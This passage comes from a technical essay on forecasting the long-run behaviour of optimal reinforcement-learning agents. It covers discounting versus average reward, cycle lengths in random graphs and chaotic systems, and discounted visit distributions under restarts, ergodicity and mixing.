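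The agent therefore spends at most 2n/Δ + n steps away from the best cycles, regardless of T. If the deadline is ten times further away, the agent spends the extra time in the best ending. The bound is often loose. In the small environment, where the agent can visit at most four different states on any route, the bound is 164 steps away from R2, but the agent spends only two.

An agent with a deadline may leave its loop near the end. Suppose the loop gives a reward of 0.6 per step, and the agent can move at any time to an exit that gives a reward of 5 once and nothing afterwards. An average-reward agent never takes the exit. A discounting agent with γ above 0.88 never takes it either, because staying is worth more at every step. An agent with a deadline stays in the loop until its last step, when it takes the exit. An observer who looked only at the final state would conclude that the agent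 had been heading for the exit all along, even though it spent almost all its time in the loop. Agents with deadlines therefore need separate forecasts for where they end up and where they spend their time.

If the environment resets after each deadline, the agent keeps returning to Start, so it continues to spend part of its time in states it passes through only once per episode. With ten-step episodes, the agent heading for R2 spends a tenth of its time in Start, a tenth in R0 and eight tenths in R2.

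### Discounts and length limits in reasoning

An observer of a trained agent can tell which case applies from the discount rate and maximum episode length used in training. The discounted case has a discount rate below 1 and no effective limit on episode length, while the deadline case has a discount rate of 1 and a limit.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies discounting to systems that reason at length before they answer. Such a system always ends with a finished answer, after which it earns nothing more. Its average reward over an endless future is therefore zero whatever it does, so average reward can't predict its behaviour. Discounting gives it a reason to finish sooner. The paper adapts the Blackwell argument to show that a discount rate close enough to 1 can favour a policy with the shortest expected length among the most accurate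 policies available.

How close γ must be to 1 again depends on the distances involved. Suppose a short answer is correct with probability 0.6, and k more steps of reasoning would make it certain. The discounting system continues only if γᵏ exceeds 0.6, the same condition as at the fork. With γ = 0.99, it will take at most 50 extra steps. If the better answer takes 5,000 extra steps, γ has to be above about 0.9999. With γ = 1 and a limit on length, extra steps don't reduce the return as long as the answer fits within the limit, so the system has no reason to prefer a shorter route to the same accuracy.

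## Predicting whether the agent stays in one state or cycles

Whether an optimal agent stays in one state or keeps moving depends on which moves the environment allows and whether rewards are attached to states or to moves. Suppose states A, B, C and D have rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the agent maximises average reward.

| Possible moves | Best ending | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| From any state to any state, including itself | Stay in A | 0.9 |
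| From any state to any other state | Alternate between A and B | 0.8 |
| Only A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A | Go round all four | 0.55 |

The first two rows follow from dominance, because only single states are undominated if the agent can stay in any state, and only two-state alternations are undominated if it can't stay. On the ring, the agent ends up in the same cycle whatever the rewards are. So an observer who doesn't know the rewards can predict the length of the cycle in all three cases, as long as no two rewards are equal.

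Many environments let the agent stay in some states but not others. Suppose it can move between any two of four states but can't stay in A. Alternating between A and B earns 0.8, while staying in B earns 0.7, so it alternates. If it could stay in A, it would. When the agent can move between any two states, whether it settles in one depends only on whether it can stay in the best one. If the observer considers each state equally likely to be the best, the probability that the agent settles in one state equals the share of states in which it can stay.

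Shortcuts also shorten cycles. Suppose the agent on the ring can also move from C straight back to A. Going round A, B and C earns an average of 2/3 per step, compared with 0.55 for going round all four states, so the agent skips D. It would include D only if D's reward were above 2/3. In general, adding a detour to a cycle raises the average reward exactly when the states on the detour have a higher average reward than the rest of the cycle.

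### Rewards on moves

Rewards can also depend on the move, as when an agent pays a different travel cost on each road. Suppose the agent can move from any of the four states to any other. The moves from A to B and from C to D earn 0.9, those from B to C and from D to A earn 0.8, and every other move earns 0.5. Cycling through A, B, C and D in order earns an average of 0.85 per step. Alternating between A and B earns only 0.7 per step, because the move from B back to A earns 0.5.

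If the agent cannot stay in place, the four states allow 20 simple cycles: six of length two, eight of length three and six of length four. Each cycle is uniquely optimal in the long run for some rewards, such as 1 for each move in the cycle and 0 for every other move. When each reward depends on the state alone, only the six cycles of length two can be uniquely optimal.

Mathieu and Wilson (2012), in *The min mean-weight cycle in a random network*, studied how long the best cycle is in a large environment of this kind. They take a complete graph of n states, in which the agent can move from any state to any other but can't stay, give each move an independent random cost from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and look for the cycle with the lowest mean cost. The observer can turn this into a problem about rewards by setting each move's reward to 1 minus its cost. The same cycle is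 still best, because its mean reward is 1 minus its mean cost.

Mathieu and Wilson found that the length of the best cycle depends on whether its mean cost is below or above 1/(en), where n is the number of states and e is about 2.718. With 100 states, this threshold is 0.0037, or a mean reward of 0.9963. Below the threshold, the cycle's length follows a fixed probability distribution however large n is, while above it the length grows without limit as n grows. The limiting probabilities for directed graphs, where a move and its reverse have separate costs, are as follows.

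| Length of the best cycle | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 0.062 |
| 4 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 0.027 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.069 |
| Over 10, but not growing with n | 0.154 |
| Growing with n | 0.531 |

The best cycle is therefore more likely than not to be long.

The threshold comes from counting cheap cycles. There are about nᵏ/k cycles of length k, and each has a mean cost of at most c/n with probability of about (ck/n)ᵏ/k!. Multiplying these gives the expected number of such cycles, which for large k is close to

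(ce)ᵏ / (√(2π)·k^(3/2)).

If c is below 1/e, the expected number of low-cost cycles of length k shrinks quickly as k grows, so nearly all low-cost cycles are short. If c is above 1/e, the expected number grows with k, so many low-cost cycles are long. At exactly 1/e, the expected numbers for all lengths add up to only 1 − 1/e, or 0.632. The number of low-cost cycles approximately follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability that there are none is e^(−0.632), or 0.531. In that case the agent has to accept a cost just above the threshold, where the available cycles are long.

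The same calculation can include the option to stay in each state, also at a random cost. The expected number of cycles at the threshold then rises from 0.632 to 1, and the probability of a long cycle falls to 1/e, or 0.368. The agent stays in a single state with probability (1 + e⁻²)/4, or 0.284, so predicting that it will do so is usually wrong, even when it can stay in any state.

Mathieu and Wilson proved only a lower bound for the long cycles, of about (2/π²)·(log n)²·log log n. Ding, Sun and Wilson (2015), in *Supercritical minimum mean-weight cycles*, found the actual rate of growth, which is (log n)³. They also showed that the mean cost in this case is

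(1/(en))·[1 + π²/(2(log n)²)], with an error of order 1/(log n)³ inside the brackets.

Ding and colleagues explain these figures by tracking the running total of how far the cost of each move on a cycle is above or below the cycle's average. Measured in units of that average, the total can vary by only about log n, because a stretch of moves that falls further below average is unlikely to exist anywhere in the graph. Each step multiplies the probability that a random walk stays within this narrow band by about 1 − π²/(2(log n)²), so the mean cost has to be higher by the same proportion to compensate. At that cost, the graph contains on average only about 1/(log n)³ suitable cycles of each length, so it takes about (log n)³ different lengths before one is likely to exist.

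With 1,000 states, (log n)³ is about 330, but the theorem doesn't specify the multiplying constant, so 330 isn't a prediction of the cycle's length. The probabilities for short cycles also hold if rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, because they depend only on how many moves have costs close to zero. The theorem does not cover rewards without an upper limit.

### Rewards that depend on a long history

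If an agent's reward depends on several past moves, each recent history becomes a separate state. Suppose an agent chooses 0 or 1 at every step. If its reward depends on its last two choices, the three simple cycles are always 0, always 1, and alternating between them. If it depends on the last three choices, there are six simple cycles, and the longest repeats 0011. If it depends on the last four, there are 19, and the longest has eight steps. The maximum cycle length doubles with each additional past choice that affects the reward.

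If the reward depends on an endless sequence of choices, the number of states becomes infinite and the agent may never repeat itself. Ergodic optimisation, which Jenkinson (2017) surveys in *Ergodic optimization in dynamical systems*, studies this case. It considers a dynamical system (a fixed rule that moves each point of a space to another point) and a function that gives each point a value. The problem is to find the orbit (the sequence of points visited from a given start) with the highest long-run average value. An equivalent problem is to find the invariant distribution (one that the rule leaves unchanged) with the highest average value, which plays the role of a recurrent state distribution.

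The rule leaves the agent no choice after the start, but choosing the starting point can amount to choosing every later move. In Jenkinson's main example, the points are numbers between 0 and 1, and the rule doubles each number and drops the whole-number part. In binary, this deletes the first digit after the point, so choosing the starting number means choosing an endless sequence of 0s and 1s.

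Suppose the reward at x is sin(2πx). It is highest at x = ¼, where it equals 1, but the rule then takes the agent to ½ and then to 0, where it stays and earns nothing. The best orbit repeats the digits 0001 and visits 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15. It earns 0.484 per step, compared with 0.441 for repeating 001 and 0.444 for repeating 00001.

Jenkinson also considers the rewards cos(2π(x − θ)), which peak at the point θ on the circle. For almost every θ, the best orbit is periodic, meaning it repeats after finitely many steps. The exceptions have total length zero, but there are infinitely many of them, and for these the best long-run behaviour never repeats.

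### Why short cycles are common

Hunt and Ott (1996), in *Optimal Periodic Orbits of Chaotic Systems Occur at Low Period*, found numerically that the best orbit is usually a short cycle. They varied a parameter of the reward function in several chaotic systems, where small differences between starting points grow quickly. The share of parameter values whose best orbit had period p or more fell exponentially as p increased, and the values whose best orbit never repeated had total length zero.

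A long cycle often passes through almost the same situation twice, and the agent can then split it into two shorter ones. Hao, Koval and Li (2026), in *Prevalence of the periodicity of maximizing measures*, give the example of a ten-step cycle that contains the block 1020 twice and splits into two five-step cycles, 10201 and 10202. If similar histories earn similar rewards, the long cycle's average reward is close to the mean of the two short cycles' averages, so it can beat both only narrowly.

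This reasoning doesn't apply to Mathieu and Wilson's model, because the reward for each move is independent of all the others. Two states may have nearly identical rewards on some moves and very different rewards on the next, so returning to a similar state can't substitute for returning to the same one. The observer should check whether similar states carry similar rewards before predicting a short cycle.

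Even then, the best cycle isn't guaranteed to be short. Zoldi and Greenside, in *Comment on "Optimal Periodic Orbits of Chaotic Systems"*, computed cycles in the Lorenz system, a simplified model of a heated fluid, and used the rate of heat transport as the reward. The shortest cycles had lower average rewards than the chaotic motion, whose long-run average was 2.68, and longer cycles had the highest averages. Yang, Hunt and Ott (2000) later varied the system's equations along with the reward and found numerically that the best cycles were typically short again.

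### What mathematicians have proved by 2026

According to the typical periodic optimisation conjecture, the best long-run behaviour in suitably chaotic systems is periodic for typical reward functions. "Typical" has two meanings, and the observer needs to know which one a theorem uses.

In the topological sense, a property is typical if it holds on an open dense set of reward functions. This means that any reward function is arbitrarily close to one with the property, and functions with the property keep it under small enough changes. An open dense set can still have a very low probability. For example, we can list the fractions between 0 and 1 and surround the first with an open interval of length 0.005, the second with one of length 0.0025, and so on, halving the length each time. Together the intervals form an open dense set, but a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has at most a 1%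 chance of falling in one of them.

The topological results came earlier and cover more systems. Contreras proved in 2016 that periodic optima are typical in this sense for expanding maps and Lipschitz rewards. An expanding map pushes nearby points apart at every step, and a Lipschitz reward changes between two points by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. *Joint typical periodic optimization* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends this to cases where both the map and the reward vary. The family of maps it covers includes many for which periodic optima aren't typical when only the reward varies.

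Huang, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Typical periodic optimization for dynamical systems*, proved the topological version for all sofic shifts. A sofic shift is the set of label sequences produced by walks through a finite graph with labelled moves, so the result covers an observer who sees only the labels, even when different moves share one. They also built the first system in which the conjecture fails even though cycles can approximate every invariant distribution. This failure can't occur in a finite environment, because the state sequences an agent can follow there always form a sofic shift.

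Results showing that periodic optima have probability one are more useful to an observer who wants to assign probabilities. An infinite-dimensional space of reward functions has no uniform distribution, so mathematicians use a concept called prevalence instead. A property is prevalent if there is a single distribution of random noise that, when added to any reward function, produces a reward function with that property with probability one. An observer can apply such a theorem if their prior is a best guess plus noise of that kind. A prior concentrated on a few hand-written rewards may still give high probability to the exceptions.

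In *Typicality of periodic optimization over an expanding circle map* (2025), Gao, Shen and Zhang proved both versions of the conjecture for smooth rewards and a class of expanding maps of the circle. The preprint by Hao, Koval and Li is more directly relevant to finite environments because they prove prevalence for subshifts of finite type, which are sets of endless sequences that avoid a finite list of forbidden blocks. The routes through a finite deterministic environment form such a set, where the forbidden blocks are the pairs of states that aren't possible moves. The reward at each step may depend on the whole route from that point on, as long as the influence of later states fades geometrically. Reversing time gives the same result for rewards that depend on the past. Previous results for sequences required the influence to fade faster.

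The theorem also shows that, for almost all such rewards, a small enough change to the reward doesn't change the best cycle. But it doesn't limit that cycle's length. Zhang, Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Maximizing Families and Typical Periodic Optimization for Almost Additive Sequences*, construct a system where periodic optima are typical and there is one cycle of every length, each of which is the unique best for an open set of rewards. The evidence for Hunt and Ott's claim that long periods are exponentially rare is therefore still mainly numerical.

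### Cycles caused by impatience

A discounting agent may cycle in an environment where an average-reward agent would settle into one state. The best-known examples come from optimal growth theory, which studies how an economy should divide its output between consumption and investment. In each period, a planner with capital stock x chooses the next stock y and receives a reward u(x, y). The function u is concave, meaning that the reward for an average of two choices is at least the average of their rewards.

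If the planner maximises average reward and the reward u(current stock, next stock) is concave, a steady stock does at least as well as any cycle. Over a full cycle, the current stock and the next stock run through the same values, so they have the same mean m. By concavity, the average reward over the cycle is then at most u(m, m), which the planner could earn by keeping the stock at m.

A discounting planner may do something else. Suppose the stock lies between 0 and 1 and the reward is

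u(x, y) = 32x − 4y − 6x² − 8xy − 3y².

The best steady stock is 14/17, or about 0.82, which earns 11.5 per period. But if γ = ½, the best policy is to choose y = 1 − x in every period. We can check this by adding the effect of y on the present reward to its discounted effect on the next one. If z is the stock after next, the total is 12 − 8x − 12y − 4z, which is zero when y = 1 − x and z = x.

Starting from 0, the planner alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Moving up gives a reward of −7 and moving down gives 26, for an average of 9.5. The discounted total at the start is 8, compared with 6.2 for moving directly to 14/17 and staying there. If γ is above ½, the swings die out and the stock settles at a single level. The environment and the reward are the same in both cases, so the discount rate alone causes the cycle.

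Boldrin and Montrucchio (1986), in *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths*, proved a much more general result. They showed how to take any twice-differentiable rule that maps the present stock to the next and construct a growth problem for which that rule is optimal, if γ is small enough. Some of these rules produce long cycles or chaos. So an observer who knows only that the planner is optimal and its reward is concave can't rule out any smooth pattern of behaviour without a lower limit on γ.

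In *Period Three Implies Heavy Discounting*, Sorger showed that with a one-dimensional stock and strictly concave rewards, a cycle of period three requires an interest-style discount rate above 82%, or γ below about 0.55. Mitra then found the exact upper bound on γ, ((√5 − 1)/2)², or about 0.382, as did Nishimura and Yano (1996) in *On the least upper bound of discount factors*. Deng, Khan and Mitra (2020), in *Exact parametric restrictions for 3-cycles in the RSS model*, describe the two discoveries as independent and simultaneous.

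A short calculation shows why γ can't be higher. Suppose the stock cycles from low to middle to high and back to low. The marginal value of capital at each stock is the value to the planner of one more unit, which falls as the stock rises. For any two of the three stocks, let M be the difference in stock multiplied by the difference in marginal value.

1. At each step, the planner maximises the reward plus the discounted value of the next stock, minus the value of the present one. It can't gain by swapping one step of the cycle for another. Adding these conditions for two steps shows that M for any pair is at least γ times M for the pair that follows it.
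2. Low and middle lead to middle and high, which lead to high and low. If M₁, M₂ and M₃ are the values for these pairs, then M₁ ≥ γM₂ and M₂ ≥ γM₃.
3. The gap between low and high is the sum of the two smaller gaps, in both stock and price, so √M₃ is at least √M₁ + √M₂.
4. Let s = √(M₁/M₂). Then γ is at most s² and also at most 1/(1 + s)². As s rises, s² rises and 1/(1 + s)² falls, so the highest possible γ is where they are equal. This happens when s(1 + s) = 1, which gives s = (√5 − 1)/2 and γ = s² ≈ 0.382.

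A cycle in the opposite direction gives the same bound, so a three-period cycle is impossible in this kind of problem when γ = 0.9 or 0.99. The bound doesn't apply to cycles of period two, since examples like the one above exist for any γ below 1. It also doesn't apply to environments with a few separate states, where the agent can't choose an average of two moves. On a three-state ring, for example, the agent cycles at every discount rate.

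### Choosing a default forecast

If the observer knows the reward and the agent maximises average reward, Karp's algorithm finds the best cycle and no default is necessary. Otherwise, the observer can choose one as follows:

1. **Check which cycles are possible.** If the agent can only go round one long ring, predict that ring.
2. **If rewards belong to states, check where the agent can stay.** Predict a fixed state if it can stay in most of the states that might be best. If it usually can't stay but can move freely between states, predict a two-state cycle. If moves are more restricted, compare the shortest cycles first and add detours only where they are likely to raise the average.
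3. **If rewards belong to moves or histories, ask whether similar situations earn similar rewards.** If they do, predict a short cycle. If the rewards are unrelated and the agent can move between almost any two of a large number of states, a long cycle is the better default when it can't stay. When it can, a short cycle or fixed state is somewhat more likely than a long cycle.
4. **Check the discount rate.** If the agent can adjust its state continuously and its rewards are concave, predict a fixed state when γ is close to 1, unless the rewards are known to favour alternation at that γ. At a low γ, don't assume that the agent will come to rest.

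## Choosing which summary of long-run behaviour to predict

An observer who forecasts where an agent settles makes two separate choices. The first is which criterion to attribute to the agent, such as average reward or discounting at a particular rate, and this determines the policy. The second is what to report about the resulting behaviour, which depends on what the forecast is for.

Every fixed policy in a finite environment has a recurrent state distribution, whatever criterion the agent used to choose it. In the earlier example where the agent's choice changes from O to R2 at γ = 5/6, an agent with γ = 0.8 settles in O and one with γ = 0.9 settles in R2. Although both agents discount future rewards, each has a long-run share of 1 in its final state.

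An observer who confuses the two choices can go wrong in two ways. If they use average reward to predict the agent with γ = 0.8, they get the wrong policy and forecast R2. If they find the right policy for γ = 0.9 but then weight each visit by γᵗ, they report that the agent spends 10% of its time in Start and 9% in R0, although it visits each state only once.

The opposite mistake is to ignore early behaviour because the agent does. In *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead*, Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026) describe average reward as a criterion under which "transient effects vanish", but they vanish only from the agent's objective. If a robot crosses a flower bed once on the way to its charger, the crossing doesn't affect its average reward, but the gardener would still want to know about it in advance.

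### Six summaries of one agent

In the earlier example, the agent goes from Start through L0 to L1 and then alternates between L1 and L2. An observer could describe this behaviour in at least six ways.

| Summary | Question | What it leaves out | This agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent class | Which states will the agent never leave? | Time in each state, order of visits | L1 and L2 |
| Recurrent state distribution | What share of its time goes to each state in the long run? | Order of visits, route to the ending | ½ each in L1 and L2 |
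| Cycle with period and phase | Where is the agent at a given late step? | Route to the ending | Period 2, in L1 at even steps |
| Frequencies over the first N steps | What will a record of N steps contain? | Whether the agent ever returns to a state | For N = 10: Start 0.1, L0 0.1, L1 0.4, L2 0.4 |
| Discounted visit distribution | How much weight does each state have in the agent's discounted total? | Whether the agent ever returns to a state | For γ = 0.9: Start 0.10, L0 0.09, L1 0.43, L2 0.38 |
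| Time until the ending | When does the long-run forecast begin to apply? | Which ending it is | 2 steps |

The cycle with its phase is the most detailed description of an ending, and the observer can work out the shares and the class from it. The shares and the class don't determine the cycle, because cycles that visit the same states in a different order have the same shares. When transitions are random, there may be no fixed cycle. In that case, if the agent has entered a recurrent class of period 1, the long-run shares are also the probabilities of finding it in each state at any sufficiently late step.

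The time an agent takes to reach its long-run behaviour needs a separate forecast, because the other summaries of that behaviour contain no information about it. In an environment where the agent takes a long time to get there, that time can matter more than the long-run behaviour itself.

### Discounted visits and observed frequencies

Suppose an agent passes through 100 states once each and then stays in a final state forever. If γ = 0.99, the share of discounted visits that falls on the first 100 states is

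(1−γ)(1 + γ + … + γ⁹⁹) = 1 − γ¹⁰⁰ = 0.634.

About 63% of the discounted visits are therefore to states that the agent never returns to. The agent spends 1% of a 10,000-step run in those states, and their share of the recurrent state distribution is zero. The next table gives the same comparison for shorter and longer approaches.

| States on the way | Discounted visits, γ = 0.99 | First 1,000 steps | First 10,000 steps | Long run |
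|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10% | 1% | 0 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 50% | 5% | 0 |

Discounted visit counts resemble a short record of the agent's behaviour because early steps get most of the weight. Arda and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon, which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99. At that γ, the first 69 steps get half of the weight and the first 230 get nine tenths. The first 100 states visited get 63% of the weight, the same share they would have in an unweighted record of 158 steps.

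A discounted share also mixes up how long the agent spends in a state with how early it gets there. With γ = 0.99, a share of one half could describe a state that the agent occupies for its first 69 steps and then leaves for good, or one that it enters at step 69 and never leaves. The starting state always has a share of at least 1−γ, even if the agent leaves it at once. Arda and Eryilmaz point out that this minimum makes discounted problems easier to analyse, and that average reward has no equivalent in the environments they study, because the long-run distribution there does not depend on the starting state. The minimum is a drawback when forecasting where the agent ends up, because it gives weight to the starting state even if the agent is certain never to return.

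The discounted visit distribution is still useful for understanding the agent's choice. In the example, the approach carries 63% of the weight in the agent's calculation, so modest rewards there can outweigh a better ending.

### Processes that restart

The discounted visit distribution is also the right report for a process that keeps returning to its start. Suppose that each step is an ordinary one with probability γ, and that otherwise a technician puts the agent back in Start. At a late step, the most recent restart was exactly t steps ago if one happened then and none has happened since, which has probability (1−γ)γᵗ. The agent is then wherever its policy leads t steps after Start. The long-run probability of finding it in state s is therefore

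(1−γ) · Σ γᵗ·P(sₜ = s), for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on,

where P(sₜ = s) is the probability that an agent without restarts is in s at step t. This is the discounted visit distribution.

Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, prove the same result with matrices. Let μ be the distribution of starting states, P the transition matrix under the policy, and d the discounted visit distribution, so that

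d = (1−γ)(μ + γμP + γ²μP² + …).

Multiplying by γP turns each term into the next one, so the product is the same sum without its first term:

γdP = d − (1−γ)μ, and therefore d = γdP + (1−γ)μ.

The right-hand side is the distribution one step later in the restarting process, because a share γ of the probability moves according to P and the rest returns to μ. The distribution d therefore stays the same from step to step, and it is the only one that does when γ is below 1, because the equation then has only one solution.

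We can check this with the alternating agent from the table, using γ = 0.9. Restarts put the agent in Start for 0.1 of all steps, and it spends 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of them in L0. It enters L1 from L0 or L2, so its share there is 0.9 × (0.09 + 0.3837) = 0.4263. It enters L2 from L1, so its share there is 0.9 × 0.4263 = 0.3837. These shares equal its discounted visits. Dai and Gluzman note that the transition matrix with restarts is known as the Google matrix. It describes an imaginary reader who follows links between web pages and sometimes jumps to a new page instead. The share of time the reader spends on a page measures the page's importance.

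In the example with 100 states on the way, an agent with restarts actually spends 63% of its time in those states, because it returns to its start every 100 steps on average, often before completing the approach. *Hitting times* are the times a process takes to reach given states, and *Hitting Times in Markov Chains with Restart* (2015) studies them for processes of this kind. To complete an approach of k steps, the agent needs k steps in a row without a restart, which takes (γ⁻ᵏ − 1)/(1−γ) steps on average. This is 173 steps for k = 100 and about 15,100 for k = 500.

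The observer has to use the probability of an actual restart, which may differ from the agent's discount rate. If the agent has γ = 0.99 but restarts only once in 10,000 steps on average, the observer should calculate the weights with 0.9999, and the agent spends 1% of its time in the 100 early states.

Restarts can also affect the policy if the agent takes them into account. In the restarting process, its average reward is the dot product of d with the rewards, which equals 1−γ times its discounted total from the start. An agent that maximises average reward and knows about the restarts therefore chooses like a discounting agent in the original environment. At the earlier fork between a near loop and a better but more distant one, if each step has a 1% chance of returning it to the fork, it chooses the near loop over crossing 51 unrewarded steps to the far one. An agent that doesn't know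 about the restarts sets out for the far loop each time.

The timing of restarts matters as well as their average frequency. In *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang proves that when a task repeatedly ends and restarts, the long-run share of time spent in a state equals the expected number of visits to it per episode divided by the expected episode length. If episodes continue with probability γ after every step, these shares again form the discounted visit distribution. If every episode lasts exactly 100 steps, the agent in the example spends all its time on the approach and none in its final state. With random restarts at the same average interval, it would spend 37% of its time in the final state.

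An observer with a simulator can estimate discounted visits by starting many runs, stopping each one with probability 1−γ after every step, and recording where it stops. *A Tale of Sampling and Estimation in Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats this as a general estimation problem in which the sampler also chooses when to reset the process. Arda and Eryilmaz note that random stopping gives unbiased estimates for a discounted criterion, while average reward has no such stopping rule. An observer who wants the long-run shares has to cut each run off, and the early steps then bias the estimate.

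### The average over possible agents

When the reward is unknown, the observer has a probability for each ending and may want to combine them into one set of shares. In the small environment with independent uniform rewards, an average-reward agent stays in L1 with probability 0.200 and alternates between L1 and L2 with probability 0.094. Its expected share of time in L1 is therefore

0.200 + ½ × 0.094 = 0.247.

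L1 has the highest expected share of any state, since O, R1 and R2 each have an expected share of 0.235. But the agent is less likely to stay in L1 than in O, R1 or R2, so the prediction depends on which summary of its long-run behaviour we choose.

| Question | Best single answer | Probability or share |
|---|---|---|
| Which way does the agent go from Start? | Right | 0.471 |
| Which ending does it reach? | Staying in O, R1 or R2 (tied) | 0.235 each |
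| Which state has the highest expected share of its time? | L1 | 0.247 |
| Which state is most likely to be part of its ending? | L1 | 0.294 |
| Where is a very patient discounting agent at step 1,000? | O, R1 or R2 (tied) | 0.235 each |
| Where is it at step 1,001? | L1 | 0.294 |

The last two rows differ because a discounting agent that alternates on the left goes to L2 first, so it is in L1 only at odd steps. At step 1,000, only the agents that stay in L1 are there, and at step 1,001 the alternating agents are there too.

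An optimal agent here spends all, half or none of its time in L1, so no possible agent has the averaged shares, which put L1 at 24.7%. The average also overstates how much an agent moves around. If the observer picks two late steps at random from one agent's life, the agent is in the same state at both with probability 1 if it stays put and ½ if it alternates. Averaged over all possible agents, this probability is 0.953. Treating the averaged shares as those of a single agent would give 0.229 and imply that the agent moves among five states.

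*The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) studies the same problem for repeated runs of one policy. The agent's objective depends on how often it visits each state, as it would for an agent that should explore evenly. In one example, the policy picks one of two states at random and the agent stays there forever. Suppose each state has probability ½ and the objective is the sum of the squared long-run shares, which measures how concentrated the agent's time is. Every run then scores 1, but the distribution averaged over runs scores ½.

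Earlier work had suggested that such differences disappear when runs are infinitely long. Santos and colleagues prove that they can remain however long each run is, and derive a lower bound on them that shrinks as 1/K when the observer pools K runs. For the sum of squares, the excess over the value for the average of all agents is exactly 1/K of the excess for a single run. Pooling ten agents from the small environment would give an expected concentration of 0.302, compared with 0.953 for one agent and 0.229 for the average over all agents.

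Averaging is harmless when the quantity of interest is linear in the shares, as average reward and the expected number of visits across a fleet are. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents with independently drawn rewards and wants to know how many chargers to install in L1. The expected number of agents there, averaged over late steps, is 247. But if the agents are very patient discounters and all leave Start together, the number depends on the phase, with about 200 in L1 at even steps and 294 at odd steps, so 247 chargers would usually be too few at odd steps.

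### Time averages and averages over many runs

Chance in the environment produces a similar gap even when the observer knows the policy exactly. The observer can average over one long run or across many runs at the same step. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call the rewards of a process *ergodic* if these two averages agree at every step. If the reward is 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else, this means that the share of time one long run spends in that state equals the share of runs that are in it at any given step.

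The first example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per step. A direct route takes 10 steps, but each trip carries a 1% chance that someone in the crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. On the first trip, the direct route earns about 89 points and the safe route earns 80. However, a robot that always takes the direct route survives 100 trips with probability 0.37 and 1,000 trips with probability 0.00004. It makes 99 deliveries on average, for a total of 8,910 points. A robot that always takes the safe route exceeds that total after 112 trips.

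On the direct route, this robot is certain to be destroyed eventually, but 90% of robots survive the first ten trips. The observer therefore needs to report not only the long-run outcome but also its timing, such as the fact that half of the robots are destroyed within 69 trips.

Baumann and colleagues list absorbing states, their name for terminal states, among the things that break ergodicity. The robot example does fail their strict definition, because the average over robots on the first trip is far from the long-run average of zero. Their weaker, asymptotic definition compares the long-run average of one run with the average over many runs at late steps. The robot example meets this definition because every run ends in the same state. If there were two absorbing states and a run might reach either, it would fail the weaker definition too.

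They prove that the asymptotic version holds if the Markov chain has one recurrent class and a period of 1. From any starting state, the probability of being in each state at a given step then converges to the long-run distribution as the number of steps grows. The share of time spent in each state along a single run converges to the same distribution, by the law of large numbers for Markov chains. An observer of an optimal agent needs these conditions to hold only for the optimal policy, even if other policies have several recurrent classes. If the agent always begins in the same state, recurrent classes it can't reach from there don't matter.

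An agent that alternates between L1 and L2 has a period of 2. If many copies of it start in the same state, they are all in L1 at one step and all in L2 at the next, even though each copy spends half its time in each state. Averaging the copies over two consecutive steps recovers this even split. Baumann and colleagues consider periodicity a minor restriction in practice, since a small chance of remaining in a state is enough to remove it.

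Averaging over time does not help when a run may enter any of several recurrent classes. For example, the earlier agent that keeps trying to go left ends in either L1 or O. An observer should report the probability of each ending and give the shares of time separately for each.

The gap can be much larger when rewards multiply. In another of their examples, an agent repeatedly bets all its wealth on a coin flip, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% per round, so an agent that starts with 100 has an expected 13,150 after 100 rounds. If exactly half the flips are heads, it ends with 0.52. Only about 14% of runs finish with more than they started with, and a few runs with enormous gains account for the high mean. The example falls outside finite MDPs because wealth has no upper limit, but it shows that a correct expectation can be far from the result of a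 typical run.

### How slow mixing delays the limit

Even when one run and many runs agree in the long run, they may take a long time to do so. *Mixing* is the process by which the probabilities for the current state stop depending on the starting state. Suppose an agent in R1 or R2 always tries to stay where it is, which is optimal for average reward if the two states have equal rewards and no other ending earns more. At each step, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping into the other state. In the long run, it spends half its time in each.

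If the agent begins in R1, the probability that it is there t steps later is

½ + ½·(0.998)ᵗ.

The factor 0.998 is 1 minus the two slip probabilities (1 − 0.001 − 0.001). It is the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix, and the closer it is to 1, the more slowly the chain mixes.

| Steps N | Probability of R1 after N steps | Expected share of R1 over N steps | Standard deviation of the share in one run |
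|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.909 | 0.954 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.568 | 0.716 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.05 |

After 10,000 steps, where the agent started has almost no effect on where it is. A single run may still have spent 40% or 65% of its time in R1, because the agent slips only about ten times and so its time is divided into a few long stays. An observer who watches for 100 steps would do better to treat R1 and R2 as separate outcomes. Nine in ten runs of that length contain no slip, so the correct long-run shares of one half each would describe almost none of them.

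Restarts speed up mixing because, according to Dai and Gluzman, a restart probability of 1−γ multiplies every eigenvalue except the largest by γ. With γ = 0.99, a second-largest eigenvalue of 0.998 becomes 0.988, and the influence of the initial state halves every 58 steps instead of every 346.

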